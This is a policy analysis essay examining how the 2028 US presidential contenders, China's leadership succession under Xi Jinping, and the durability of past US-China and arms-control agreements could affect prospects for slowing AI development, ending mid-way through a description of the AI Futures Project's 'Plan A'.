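McGuire, in *The Coming AI Backlash*, predicts that AI will be the most important issue of the 2028 election because job losses and misuse will start to affect people personally. He acknowledges that AI was not on Gallup's list of voters' most important issues when he wrote. Lehane (2026), in *2028*, makes the same prediction, though he is head of global affairs at OpenAI and has an interest in shaping the debate. Campaigns already act as if AI moves some votes. Technology and AI ranked sixth among the subjects of Democrats' midterm advertising, ahead of crime.

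### The contenders

The first primaries are more than a year away, and the field is still open. PBS News' *GOP midterm losses mean new openings and risks* (2026) describes politicians who had hesitated to run and are now reconsidering. The table below draws on the contenders' records in office, Stokel-Walker for Vance, Gardels's *The Next US Presidential Election Will Be About AI* for Newsom, and comments posted under Herd's *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes* (2026). An empty cell means none of these sources shows a clear position, though the contender may have stated one elsewhere.

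| Contender | Investment | Regulation | China or cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| JD Vance (Republican) | Expects AI to raise wages and create industries | Opposes "excessive regulation" | Fears that restrictions on US companies would help Beijing |
| Marco Rubio (Republican) | | | Sponsored sanctions over abuses in Xinjiang as a senator; supports Taiwan |
| Ron DeSantis (Republican) | Wants towns to be able to refuse data centers | Proposed an AI "bill of rights" for Florida; opposes overriding state laws | Proposed barring Florida agencies from using Chinese AI |
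| Gavin Newsom (Democrat) | Wants families to own shares in the AI economy | Vetoed one AI safety bill in 2024; signed a milder one in 2025 | |
| Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez (Democrat) | Leads a House bill for a national data center moratorium | Would keep the moratorium until strong AI laws pass | Would ban chip exports to countries without similar laws |
| Jon Ossoff (Democrat) | Would allow data centers but tax them | Wants mandatory screening of DNA orders, to prevent bioweapons | |
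| Kamala Harris (Democrat) | Proposed tax credits in 2024 for industries including AI | Announced the government's AI Safety Institute in 2023 | Promoted an international declaration on military AI |
| Pete Buttigieg (Democrat) | | | |

Vance has the longest record of statements. When leading AI executives asked for government oversight in September 2026, he said the request felt like a "Trojan horse", because rules that large companies can afford may shut out small ones. He dislikes concentrated corporate power, but Stokel-Walker notes that Vance reportedly helped bring Jensen Huang back as Nvidia's chief executive.

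Newsom has done the most on AI legislation. His 2025 law, the first in the country to regulate the most advanced models, requires their developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Buttigieg warned in 2025 that Americans were still underreacting to AI, though that is not a policy position.

A contender who thinks AI is powerful won't necessarily want to slow it down. According to one comment on Herd's post, Vance has read the AI Futures Project's "AI 2027" scenario and expects AI to matter a great deal, yet wants it to develop faster. The same commenter says Ocasio-Cortez calls AI a bubble but proposes the most drastic limits on it. If she took office with that view, she might restrict data centers to hold down electricity bills and protect local communities, but pay little attention to the dangers of AGI.

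Most Democrats have avoided the question of a halt. In August 2026, Axios asked nearly 20 possible presidential candidates about a demand by Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, that AI companies "stop building machines that humans cannot control". Only one answered directly, and none backed a halt (*2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI*). About half, including Harris, Newsom and Buttigieg, didn't reply. Rahm Emanuel, a former mayor of Chicago, came closest to criticising Sanders: "A pause is fine — but then what?"

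They were more willing to talk about data centers. Ocasio-Cortez and Ro Khanna, a California congressman, supported pauses, though Khanna's covered only three states. Several others wanted data centers to pay for their own energy. Axios also asked whether regulation could cause the United States to lose its lead in AI, but the replies it published were mostly about electricity and local consent.

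### Could the primaries decide what happens?

Herd argues that people who worry about AI should concentrate on the primaries, which will be open in both parties. By the general election, he expects both nominees to promise caution because voters want to hear it, so voters would have to pick a sincere candidate in the primaries. That president could slow development without waiting for Congress and seek a mutual slowdown with China. Herd thinks public opinion could shift suddenly, as it did over COVID in early 2020.

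A commenter on the post argues that AI won't decide many primary votes. He expects Vance to avoid upsetting either populists or technology companies, and the Democratic leadership to unite behind one candidate. He adds that politicians constantly meet groups who believe their cause is the most urgent, and learn to ignore them. Herd concedes that few voters put AI first today and says he should have made the argument conditional on AI becoming a bigger issue. The issue would not have to grow much. In the poll the commenter cites, only 7% of voters named immigration as their top concern, yet politicians take it very seriously.

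Candidates' promises are also a weak guide to what they would do. Khanna changed his position on data centers within a year. Governors Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania and JB Pritzker of Illinois turned against data centers they had courted. Trump abolished mandatory safety reporting and later brought back a voluntary form of review. Signed laws and the choice of advisers are better evidence, because they require a candidate to give something up. Another commenter argues that candidates' real beliefs still matter, because a president who thought AI threatened his own family would act even if most voters were indifferent.

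The election's effect also depends on when AGI arrives. Herd relied on forecasts that put much of the probability in the 2029–33 presidential term. Some forecasts, including the AI Futures Project's, have since moved earlier. The Metaculus dates imply about a 33% chance of AGI before the January 2029 inauguration, 26% during the next term and 41% after that term. So the most likely term for AGI may be the one Trump is already serving, though the next president would still decide how to use and control an AGI that arrived in 2028.

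### Three possible presidencies

Vance would probably change the least. In his first hundred days he could keep the companies' voluntary accord, speed up federal permits for data centers and continue licensing chips like the H200 for China without Congress. He would need Congress to override state AI laws or give data centers new tax breaks. That would be hard, because Republicans would have to gain six Senate seats in 2028 to reach a 50–50 tie, which his vice president could break, and ten more to reach 60. He might also drop part of Trump's policy to win the election. Adam Carlson, a progressive pollster, told Axios he worried that Vance could get ahead of most Democrats by endorsing a data center moratorium.

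A hawkish Republican could change policy towards China fastest. On the first day, the Commerce Department could stop approving H200 sales, and within weeks it could require licences for weaker chips and restrict more Chinese companies. The president could suspend AI talks with Beijing and press the Netherlands and Japan to sell China fewer chipmaking machines. Unless Congress passed a law, the next president could undo all of this just as quickly. A hawk might find the votes for one, since many Democrats also want tight chip controls. Beijing could respond to a sudden tightening by cutting off rare earths, which would hurt American chipmakers too.

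Rubio's record in the Senate suggests that he would be this kind of president, but he has served as secretary of state in the administration that approved the H200 sales. DeSantis might take a hard line on China and give states more freedom to regulate AI.

A Democrat who favored slowing AI development could cancel Trump's executive orders on AI at once and write safety conditions into government contracts. If Congress had kept the Defense Production Act in force, the president could use it to make safety reports mandatory again, as they were under Biden. The president could also refuse federal land for data centers, though most are on private land and get their main permits from states and towns. An invitation would be enough to bring Beijing into talks about a joint slowdown.

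Ordering companies to stop training new models would be much harder. Herd thinks a concerned president could "easily slow development", but the courts might object. When Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled less than two months later that he had no authority to do so. Two months could still be valuable in an emergency. Some companies might also agree to a pause, since several asked for slower development in September 2026.

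Congress would have to pass a law to impose a national data center moratorium or compulsory licensing of advanced models. Sanders's plan, described by Gardels, to take half of the largest AI companies' stock for a public wealth fund would also need a law. Democrats would have to win four more Senate seats, persuade some Republicans or abolish the 60-vote rule, which a simple majority can do. Some Democratic senators might refuse, because few leading Democrats have endorsed even a moratorium. Newsom, for example, would more likely turn California's safety rules into a national law and let construction continue.

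With a lead of six to nine months over China, the United States could pause AI development for a few months and probably stay ahead. A longer pause by the United States alone could let China catch up, especially if American companies kept selling it chips. Ocasio-Cortez's bill would stop those sales as well as construction at home, so China would have to rely mainly on its own chips. A president without the votes for that bill could still halt the chip sales, then offer to resume them if Beijing agreed to slow down too.

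## What could change in China, with or without Xi?

Whoever leads China will probably keep investing heavily in advanced technology and trying to depend less on foreign suppliers, because the Party had both aims before Xi took over. A successor could more easily change how the Party treats private companies and how it deals with the United States. But Xi is likely to start a fourth term in autumn 2027, so the next few years may depend more on how he governs in his seventies, after removing many of the people he relied on.

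### How much of China's AI policy is Xi's?

In 2006, six years before Xi became leader, Hu Jintao's government published a long-term science plan. It aimed to raise spending on research and development to 2.5% of GDP by 2020 and to cut China's reliance on foreign technology to 30% or less. Its major projects included advanced chips, chipmaking machines and basic software, which are still central to Chinese policy.

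China's spending on research and development has risen at a similar rate under Hu Jintao and Xi. It was about 1.4% of GDP in 2006, 1.9% in 2012 and 2.7% in 2024, an increase of about 0.08 percentage points a year in Hu's last six years and about 0.07 under Xi. The comparison is crude because it covers all research and not just AI, but it gives no sign that Xi sped up the increase.

The State Council published China's first national AI plan in July 2017. It called for China to match the most advanced countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. Xi was in charge, but another Chinese leader would probably have issued something similar, because Google's AlphaGo program had recently beaten the world's best Go players and the Obama administration had published its own AI plan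 nine months earlier.

Xi's influence is easier to see in the crackdown on technology companies. In November 2020, regulators halted the financial company Ant Group's stock market listing two days before trading was due to begin, reportedly on Xi's orders. Ant's founder, Jack Ma, had just criticised regulators in a speech. In 2021 the government fined Ma's other company, Alibaba, 18.2 billion yuan and investigated the ride-hailing company Didi days after it listed in New York. American and European regulators were also pursuing large technology companies at the time, but less abruptly. China's approach later changed without a change of leader, as Trump's chip policy did. In February 2025 Xi met Ma and other founders, including DeepSeek's, and encouraged them to expand.

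Xi is partly responsible for China's rules on what AI may show the public. China censored the internet long before he took power in 2012, and the office that became the Cyberspace Administration opened in 2011. Under Xi, it gained far more power and began to regulate AI. Its rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022, and those on synthetic images, audio and text in January 2023. The generative AI rules of July 2023 require services to uphold "core socialist values". They exempt models not offered to the public, so they do little about the dangers of a powerful model that a company uses only internally.

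At the Politburo's AI session in April 2025, Xi called for self-reliance, warned of unprecedented risks, and asked for systems to detect and respond to them. The AI Plus plan that August covered six areas, including science, industry, public services and international cooperation. Its name recalls "Internet Plus", which Premier Li Keqiang launched in 2015.

Researchers read the 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, in slightly different ways. Chen and Shi (2026), in *China's Fourth Plenum 2025*, note that the draft dropped the usual growth target and focused on technological self-reliance and domestic demand. Self-reliance is still one of the plan's main aims, but Brookings found that it had slightly lower priority than in the previous plan, perhaps because the Party thinks it has made good progress. The Tony Blair Institute expected the plan to reinforce the message that officials who want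 promotion must develop and spread new technology.

A new leader would probably change China's goals little and its methods more. Any leader facing American chip controls would want China to make its own chips. But Xi gave security at least as much weight as economic growth, strengthened the Party's control over technology policy and made private investors nervous. A successor could reverse some of this quickly, as Xi did when he reconciled with Jack Ma.

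### The purges and the October 2026 plenum

The Central Committee, the body of a few hundred officials that formally elects the Party's leaders, met from October 26 to 29, 2026. This meeting, or plenum, was about Party discipline, whereas the equivalent meetings in the two previous five-year cycles each approved an economic plan. Carnegie Endowment's *The Spring and Autumn of Chinese Politics* (2026) compares the 2026 plenum to a meeting in October 2016, which came before a series of purges and Xi's removal of presidential term limits.

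The plenum ended with no heir apparent, according to Infobae's *Xi prepara su cuarto mandato sin delfín y con la cúpula diezmada* ("Xi prepares his fourth term without an heir and with the leadership decimated", 2026). The plenum also confirmed the expulsion of 33 civilian and military officials. That week, the Party's discipline agencies announced that they had punished 680,000 people between January and September, including 105 of provincial or ministerial rank or higher.

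Attendance at the Central Committee's plenums roughly indicates how many senior officials have been removed. In October 2025, 168 of the 205 full members attended, the lowest share since 1976 according to the Egmont Institute, a Brussels think tank. A year later, People's Daily Online reported that 162 full members and 117 alternates attended. That total, 279, is 97 fewer than the Party appointed in 2022, though some of the absentees may have been ill or have died.

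The armed forces have lost the most leaders. The Central Military Commission, which commands them, had seven members in 2022, and Dessein and Roctus (2025) counted four by late 2025. Xi then removed two more, including Zhang Youxia, the most senior general, leaving only himself and General Zhang Shengmin. Huizhong Wu (2026) reports in *China elevates a military general to the Politburo* that the plenum promoted Zhang Shengmin, who helps run the military's discipline agency, to the Politburo, which had been without a military member.

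The purges continued after the meeting. On November 24, Xinhua announced that Shanghai Party chief Chen Jining was under investigation for suspected "severe violations of discipline and laws" (*Shanghai Party chief Chen Jining under investigation*, 2026). Chen is an environmental scientist who once led Tsinghua University (The Straits Times, *China investigates Politburo member Chen Jining, state media reports*, 2026). Yang writes in *Xi Jinping's Succession Conundrum* (2026) that some observers had considered him a possible successor to Xi. Bishop, in *Another Politburo member goes down* (2026), counts him as the fourth member of the 2022 Politburo to fall and says "we have no idea" why. The main rumour of the previous two weeks had been about a different member, the Party chief of Chongqing.

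It isn't clear whether the purges make Xi stronger or weaker. In *Plotting the Course to Xi's Fourth Term* (August 2025), Czin argued that they showed strength, because Xi was dismissing people he had promoted while his oldest associates kept their jobs. He wrote that a better sign of trouble would be members of this inner circle losing their positions. He included Zhang Youxia, whose father had served alongside Xi's, in that circle.

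By Czin's test, Zhang's fall is a bad sign for Xi. But *Terminal Authority* (Ajirotutu, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), an analysis for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research organisation, reports that rumours had described Zhang as the most plausible challenger. Removing him may have made Xi safer for now. The longer-term risk is that other close allies conclude that loyalty won't protect them. Asia Society lists a purge of Xi's closest allies among the things that could conceivably trigger a revolt.

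### The succession dilemma

An heir could continue Xi's policies and protect his family. But a strong heir could become a rival, and the allies Xi passed over might resent the choice. Czin notes that apart from Xi and his predecessor, every heir-apparent in the history of the People's Republic has ended up dead, purged, arrested or marginalised. If Xi delays naming an heir, he keeps his authority, but his eventual successor will have less time to establish their own.

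Guoguang Wu describes a related problem he calls the dictator's dilemma. Before Xi, officials could roughly predict their careers from customary rules on age and promotion. Xi broke those rules to keep people he trusted, so an official who misses a promotion now has only Xi to blame. Xi therefore has reason to suspect disappointed officials of disloyalty, and their competitors have reason to encourage his suspicions. By October 2025 the Party had purged 8% of the Central Committee that Xi handpicked in 2022, compared with 4.8% at the same point in his first term, when he had not handpicked the committee. Corruption may explain some of these cases, but Guoguang Wu's argument explains why choosing loyal people has not ended the purges.

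The most important of the customary rules dates from 2002. Politburo members who were 68 or older at a Party Congress retired, while those aged 67 could normally stay, so the rule is known as "seven up, eight down". Xi has applied it selectively. In 2022 he kept Zhang Youxia at 72 and the diplomat Wang Yi at 69, but pushed out Li Keqiang, who was young enough to stay.

If Xi applied the rule strictly in 2027, six of the seven members of the Standing Committee would have to leave, including Xi. Only Ding Xuexiang, a vice premier who will be 65, could stay. Czin expects Xi to keep some allies past the limit without abandoning the rule entirely. If Xi exempted only himself, five seats would open. Czin counted ten members of the wider Politburo who were young enough to stay, but Chen Jining was one of them, so there are now at most nine.

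If Xi serves until 2032, almost everyone on today's Politburo, including Ding, would be too old to succeed him under the rule. A successor who met the age limit would therefore have to be someone Xi has yet to promote. This is an inference from birth dates, and Xi could break the rule again.

Ding is the most obvious candidate to take over if Xi hands over power earlier than expected or an emergency forces a change. He used to be Xi's chief of staff and now oversees science and technology. At Davos in January 2025, he compared developing AI without safety measures to driving without working brakes. That suggests he understands the case for caution, though he was speaking for Xi's government. The China scholar Xulio Ríos, quoted in Infobae, considers Ding worth watching but sees no conclusive sign that Xi has chosen him.

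Xi could choose a successor for a 2032 handover from officials born in the 1970s. Four of them had become provincial governors by late 2025, and most had long careers in state-owned companies, according to Guoguang Wu in *How Will the Next Generation of Chinese Leaders Reconcile Effective Governance*. He expects their generation to hold more than 60% of provincial leadership posts by mid-2027, up from 30%. Their careers don't show what they would do about AGI.

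Two appointments would be better evidence of who might succeed Xi. Czin thinks the clearest sign of an heir would be a younger civilian who sits on the Standing Committee and is also vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission. Chen's old job as Shanghai Party chief is also worth watching. After an earlier chief was removed in 2006, Xi got the post the following March and joined the Standing Committee that October. But people have misread such signs before. In 2017 *Foreign Policy* published an article claiming that Xi had chosen Chen Min'er, who has still not reached the Standing Committee.

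### Turbulent politics and steady policy

Czin expects politics to become more turbulent in Xi's fourth term while most policies stay the same. As Xi's old associates retire, younger officials who barely know him will compete for his favour and try to damage each other. But Xi set his main policies in his first term and has mostly made small adjustments since. Czin's main exception is Taiwan. He adds that other policies could become volatile if officials use them to fight over the succession.

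Events since August 2025 fit the forecast so far. Xi has removed his top general and a possible heir, while the Five-Year Plan has gone ahead. But Xi's record is less steady than Czin's account suggests. Policy towards Ant Group changed within days, and in December 2022 Xi suddenly abandoned the COVID restrictions he had defended for almost three years. He could keep the same aims in AI but abruptly change how he treats AI companies.

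Guoguang Wu also thinks continuity is most likely. He expects the Party to demand personal loyalty most strongly in security and propaganda, and to give more weight to competence in jobs such as technology regulation and local economic management. As a result, officials would obey cautiously and avoid experiments.

That could affect AI even if official policy didn't change, though neither author discusses it. Local officials might build data centers that nobody needs because Xi has praised AI. They might also hide an accident with a powerful model, since reporting it could end their careers. Hiding an accident would be more dangerous, because a leader can't respond to something he never hears about. In a speech published in October 2026, Xi complained that officials professed loyalty while acting on their own and that they failed to apply some instructions properly.

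### How Xi's rule could end

In *After Xi* (2021), McGregor and Blanchette asked whether Xi would rule until he could no longer do the job, be forced out, or arrange an orderly succession within five to ten years. Five years have since passed without an heir. In July 2025, Ajirotutu and colleagues judged that Xi was still dominant. They thought he might gradually lose authority to competing groups, and considered his removal the least likely outcome.

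None of these authors forecasts AI policy in each case. The effects in the table are inferences from what they say about Chinese politics.

| Outcome | AI investment | AI regulation | Cooperation with the United States | Danger over Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orderly handover | Existing plans continue | Little early change | Possible if Xi supports it | Somewhat higher early on |
| Fourth term without an heir | High, with more waste | Strict on content, poor at reporting accidents | Xi can still make a deal | Depends heavily on Taiwan's 2028 election |
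| Challenge or coup | Disrupted, then could go either way | Security agencies gain influence | Frozen at first | Lower for a planned attack, higher for an accident |
| Sudden death or incapacity | Existing projects continue | New rules wait | Nobody can make a firm promise | Higher if a new leader wants to prove himself |

An orderly handover in 2027 would leave a successor very little time to prepare. Asia Society argues that the later Xi names an heir, the weaker the heir will be. A weak general secretary might keep funding AI, since no one powerful would object, but struggle to make ministries and companies accept limits on it. Enforcing limits would be easier if Xi stayed influential behind the scenes, though foreign governments might then be unsure who was in charge.

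Xi will most likely take a fourth term without an heir. Beijing could agree to slow AI development most easily in that case, because Xi can overrule almost anyone who objects. The danger is that he will have fewer people around him willing to tell him he is wrong. Jonathan Czin and Allie Matthias of Brookings, quoted by Infobae, warn that Xi can replace the men he has removed "but not the trust".

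Taiwan's presidential election in January 2028 will matter more in this case than Chinese politics. Czin thinks that if the Democratic Progressive Party, which rejects Beijing's claim to the island, wins a fourth presidential election in a row, Xi might seize some of Taiwan's outlying islands or send military aircraft over its territory. He doubts that Xi would risk a full invasion. The purges probably make an invasion harder for now. At least 45 military and defence-industry officials were purged between 2023 and July 2025, and Ajirotutu and colleagues classify 17 of them as operational commanders. But their replacements may be more afraid to tell Xi that an operation would fail.

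A successful challenge would probably need support from the security services and several members of the Standing Committee. Ajirotutu and colleagues say the Party has never permanently removed a supreme leader, which is true only if Hua Guofeng doesn't count as one. The Central Military Commission now has too few members to organise much against Xi, but he also has fewer proven allies there to defend him. The winner would spend the first months securing the army and police. AI projects might lose money if their patrons were on the losing side. A planned attack on Taiwan would be unlikely then, but a collision between ships or aircraft could be harder to contain if nobody knew who was giving orders.

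If Xi died suddenly, a fairly small group could choose the next leader. Asia Society read Party rules as allowing 13 Politburo members to call a Central Committee meeting. The quorum was 103 members, and half of those present, as few as 52, could approve a new general secretary. Purges since that analysis may have changed the exact numbers. Cai Qi, who runs the Party's central offices, would probably hear the news first and could try to call the meeting. Asia Society counted him among a group of officials with ties to Fujian province who seemed well placed to use force in a succession. Two generals in that group, He Weidong and Miao Hua, have since been purged, so the group's advantage is smaller now.

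The timing of such a death could matter a great deal for AI. Data centers would keep running and companies would keep training models without a general secretary. But if an American company announced, before a successor was in place, that its AI could do the company's research without people, there might be nobody in Beijing with the authority to agree to a pause. Each contender for the leadership could also fear that agreeing to American terms would make him look weak.

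### A softer or more militant successor

Asia Society's case for continuity is that a successor would almost certainly owe much to Xi and would face the same competition with the United States. Relations might improve while the new leader dealt with problems at home, but a lasting settlement would be difficult. It thinks economic policy is more likely to change, with more support for private business and openness to foreign companies.

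How much changes may depend on how well China is doing when Xi leaves. According to Asia Society, his successors are more likely to keep his policies if the country is on a good path and to abandon them if it is in serious difficulty. This suggests that a successor would continue the drive for self-reliance in AI if Chinese chips had become competitive. If they were still far behind, he might spend less on them and offer Washington more in return for access to foreign chips.

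A successor might also be more militant, using force to raise his standing and prove that he controls the army, as Deng did when he invaded Vietnam. Asia Society thinks an invasion or blockade of Taiwan would still be unlikely, but that large exercises around the island or clashes on the Indian border would be more plausible. Guoguang Wu describes a hard-line future under Xi in which a crisis gives military and security officials more influence and relations with the United States get much worse. A successor who came to power in a crisis could take the same course.

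Such a leader would probably put more money into military AI and keep more of the work secret. But Guoguang Wu expects innovation to decline when loyalty matters more than competence, so the leader might still get less for the money. Foreign governments would find it harder to see how far behind China was, and could overestimate its capabilities.

A softer Chinese leader would be easier to negotiate with. Guoguang Wu thinks China would get one only if Xi lost power, which he considers the least likely of the three scenarios he describes. Economic and technological tensions would ease and growth might recover, but the rivalry would continue. Greater freedom for private companies could attract investors and researchers who left or stayed away under Xi. American officials who hope for such a leader should therefore expect stronger competition in AI, unless the two governments also agree on limits.

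Once a successor had replaced Xi's appointees, the direction of policy would be hard to predict. Many people expected Xi himself to be fairly liberal, partly because his family had suffered under Mao.

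## Would an AI agreement survive a change of leader?

An AI agreement between the United States and China would probably survive a change of leader only if the new leader expected to lose something by ending it. The agreements the two governments have made so far are a poor test of this, because they require very little of either country.

### What the two governments have agreed

Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to hold talks on the risks of AI, and their officials met in Geneva on May 14, 2024. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American technology restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement. They discussed a second round but never held one under Biden.

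On November 16, 2024, 11 days after Trump won the presidential election, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control" over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser said the two countries had never made this statement before (White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024)). Dawn reports that China's official summary included a similar statement.

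Only the nuclear statement survived the handover in January 2025. Trump's administration did not resume the Geneva talks. Neither government has publicly withdrawn the statement, but keeping it required no change in American policy, which already left the decision to use nuclear weapons to a human. Xi was in power throughout, so the handover gives no evidence of how a Chinese successor would treat an earlier leader's promise.

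Trump and Xi resumed AI talks in 2026. Fudan University (2026) credits their May meeting in Beijing with making the talks more pragmatic. On September 8, Bessent ruled out an American pause because "the Chinese won't pause", according to the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank. When Xi visited Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. They also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)).

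The two governments announced the September agreement in separate statements, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes. The statements match closely, but the Chinese one still calls the technology AI, although the White House had said both sides would call it "super intelligence", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Berkowitz adds that it isn't clear which incidents would justify using the channel.

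The leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19 and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that no written statement released after the talks included this promise, and that neither side has explained how it would work.

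| Date | Leaders | What they agreed | Form | After the next US handover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Biden and Xi | Talks on AI risks | One meeting of officials | Lapsed |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi | Human control of nuclear weapons | Similar wording in each side's summary | Still stands |
| September 2026 | Trump and Xi | Regular talks and an incident channel | Separate official statements | Due in January 2029 |
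| November 2026 | Trump and Xi | Humans involved in military decisions that use AI | Bessent's spoken account | Due in January 2029 |

A communication channel can also fail without any change of leader. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart.

### The commitment problem

Two governments may refuse an agreement that would benefit both, because each fears that the other, or the other's successor, will later break it to gain an advantage. This is called a commitment problem. An agreement can hold despite some risk that a successor will end it, and the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a model from game theory, shows how much.

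In each period, each country either keeps to a deal to slow down AI or cheats by racing. Each gets *R* if both keep to the deal and *P* if both race. If only one cheats, it gets *T*, which is more than *R*, and the other gets the worst result. Once either country cheats, both race in every later period. Let *d* be the weight a government gives to the next period compared with this one, and *q* the chance in each period that a successor ends the deal.

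Compared with mutual racing, cheating earns an extra *T* − *P* once. Keeping to the deal earns an extra *R* − *P* in every period that the deal lasts. Each further period counts for *d*(1 − *q*) times as much as the one before, because it is later and because the deal may be over by then. The total is (*R* − *P*)/(1 − *d*(1 − *q*)). This is at least as large as the gain from cheating when

*d*(1 − *q*) ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*)

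Suppose *T* is 5, *R* is 3, *P* is 1 and *d* is 0.9. The right-hand side is then 2/4, or 0.5. If *q* is 0.25, the left-hand side is 0.675 and the deal holds. If *q* is 0.5, the left-hand side is 0.45 and the deal fails while the leaders who signed it are still in office, because each would rather cheat first than wait for a successor to end it.

One risky election does less damage to an agreement than a series of them. Suppose *q* is 0.5 for a single period and 0.25 in every later one. Keeping to the deal is then worth 2 + 0.45 × 6.15, or about 4.8, more than racing, while cheating is worth 4 more than racing. The deal holds because both sides expect it to be fairly safe if it survives that election.

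Beliefs about AGI can matter even more than elections. A leader who thinks a secret lead would be decisive might put *T* at 20. The threshold then rises to 17/19, or about 0.89, and the deal fails unless *q* is below about 0.6%.

The model assumes that each side notices cheating by the next period, but a hidden AI project might go unnoticed for years. It also holds *q* fixed, although a deal that was working well should be harder for a new president to abandon. In the model, the payoffs stay the same as AI improves, and neither country can lose control of its own AI. The model also treats each country as one player, although companies would do most of the training and a president might care more about the next election than about anything after it.

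### What happened to earlier agreements

American presidents eventually abandoned all five of the agreements below. The list shows what helped some of them last longer, but not how often agreements survive, since it includes only abandoned ones.

| Agreement | Form in the United States | How others could check compliance | Changes of president it survived | How US participation ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
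| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Ratified treaty | Satellites | 5 | George W. Bush withdrew in 2002 |
| SALT II, 1979 | Signed treaty, never ratified | Satellites | 1 | Reagan stopped observing it in 1986 |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Ratified treaty | Satellites, and inspections until 2001 | 4 | Trump withdrew in 2019 |
| Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | Political commitment | International inspections | 0 | Trump withdrew in 2018 |
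| Paris Agreement, 2015 | Executive agreement | Countries' own reports on emissions | 0 | Trump left in 2020 and, after Biden rejoined, again in 2026 |

Ratification seems to help an agreement survive a change of leader. The Deep Cuts Commission's *Future Formats of Nuclear Arms Control* calls legally binding treaties the most stable form of arms control because they are comparatively hard to leave. The Senate approved the ABM Treaty, which limited missile defences, by 88–2, and the INF Treaty by 93–5. But treaties with that much support might have lasted without ratification. Both allowed withdrawal at six months' notice, and Bush left the ABM Treaty and Trump the INF Treaty without first asking Congress to vote.

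SALT II, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, lasted surprisingly well without ratification. Jimmy Carter asked the Senate to put it aside after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Reagan called it "fatally flawed" when he ran for president. Once in office, Reagan still kept roughly to its limits for more than five years, on condition that the Soviet Union did too. He did so partly because the Soviet Union might have added weapons faster than the United States without them.

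A new president can leave a deal even when inspectors find that the other side is complying. International inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its nuclear limits, but Trump withdrew from the nuclear deal because he objected to its terms, including limits that would expire. Poor verification can also help to end a deal. The INF Treaty's inspections stopped in 2001, and the United States later accused Russia of building a banned missile. The Deep Cuts Commission notes that the treaty's commission could not settle the dispute. Trump also complained that the treaty left China free to build such missiles. An AI agreement between two countries could come under similar strain if a third began to catch up.

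The Iran deal had few American beneficiaries. Boeing had agreed to sell aircraft with a list price of $16.6 billion to Iran Air, but American sanctions still kept most US companies out of Iran. The Paris Agreement had more support from companies and state governments, which kept investing in clean energy after Trump withdrew the United States from it. As with the CHIPS Act, domestic beneficiaries did more to protect the spending than the policy.

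A long notice period helped the Paris Agreement more. Trump announced his decision to leave in June 2017, but the agreement's rules delayed his exit until November 4, 2020, the day after the election he lost. Biden rejoined within weeks of taking office, but Trump's second exit took only a year.

A new president can also save an agreement. In February 2021 Biden extended New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, two days before it was due to expire. The treaty expired in February 2026 after Trump declined a Russian proposal, according to the Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Control after New START* (2026).

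### Can hawks make peace more easily?

Republican presidents ended US participation in all five agreements. Democrats had signed the three least durable ones, while Nixon and Reagan, who both had reputations as hawks, had signed the other two. Five cases are too few to establish a rule, but there is other evidence that hawks find it easier to make peace.

Michaela Mattes and Jessica Weeks tested the idea on American voters in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (2019). In survey experiments, they had people read about a future president in a dispute with China, randomly varying whether he was a hawk or a dove and whether he chose a conciliatory policy. Making a peace offer was politically easier for hawks. Voters had more confidence in the policy when a hawk chose it, and were more likely to see him as a moderate. Hawks kept this advantage whether or not the offer worked.

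*The Ratification Premium* (2018), by Sarah Kreps, Elizabeth Saunders and Kenneth Schultz, argues that a dovish president has to concede more than a hawkish one to get the Senate to approve an arms control treaty, because hawkish senators want something in return for their votes. While seeking approval for New START in 2010, for example, Barack Obama promised about $85 billion over ten years for facilities that maintain and build nuclear weapons. The Senate approved the treaty 71–26.

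Both studies are about making an agreement rather than keeping one. Still, the next president should have less reason to end a deal that had fewer opponents at the start. A deal made by Trump or Vance should therefore be more likely to last than one made by a Democrat, provided that they want one. If Democrats still had 56 Senate seats in 2029, a Democratic president would need at least 11 Republican votes to ratify a treaty. Tightening chip controls first might help to win those votes, but it could also make Beijing less willing to negotiate.

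### Plan A

The most detailed proposal for an AI agreement is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 and better known by its subtitle, "Plan A". It describes a future in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow AI development, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040* presents this future as a recommendation, not a prediction.

In the scenario, AI is the biggest issue of the 2028 election. SmarterX, a company that teaches businesses about AI, describes the candidates' competing plans, which include leading a coalition against China. The winner instead offers Beijing a deal. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote some of the plan's text, explains how it would work:

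- Both governments take control of the supply of new AI chips and trace the existing ones through sales records.
- They move the chips to data centers that the other country can inspect.
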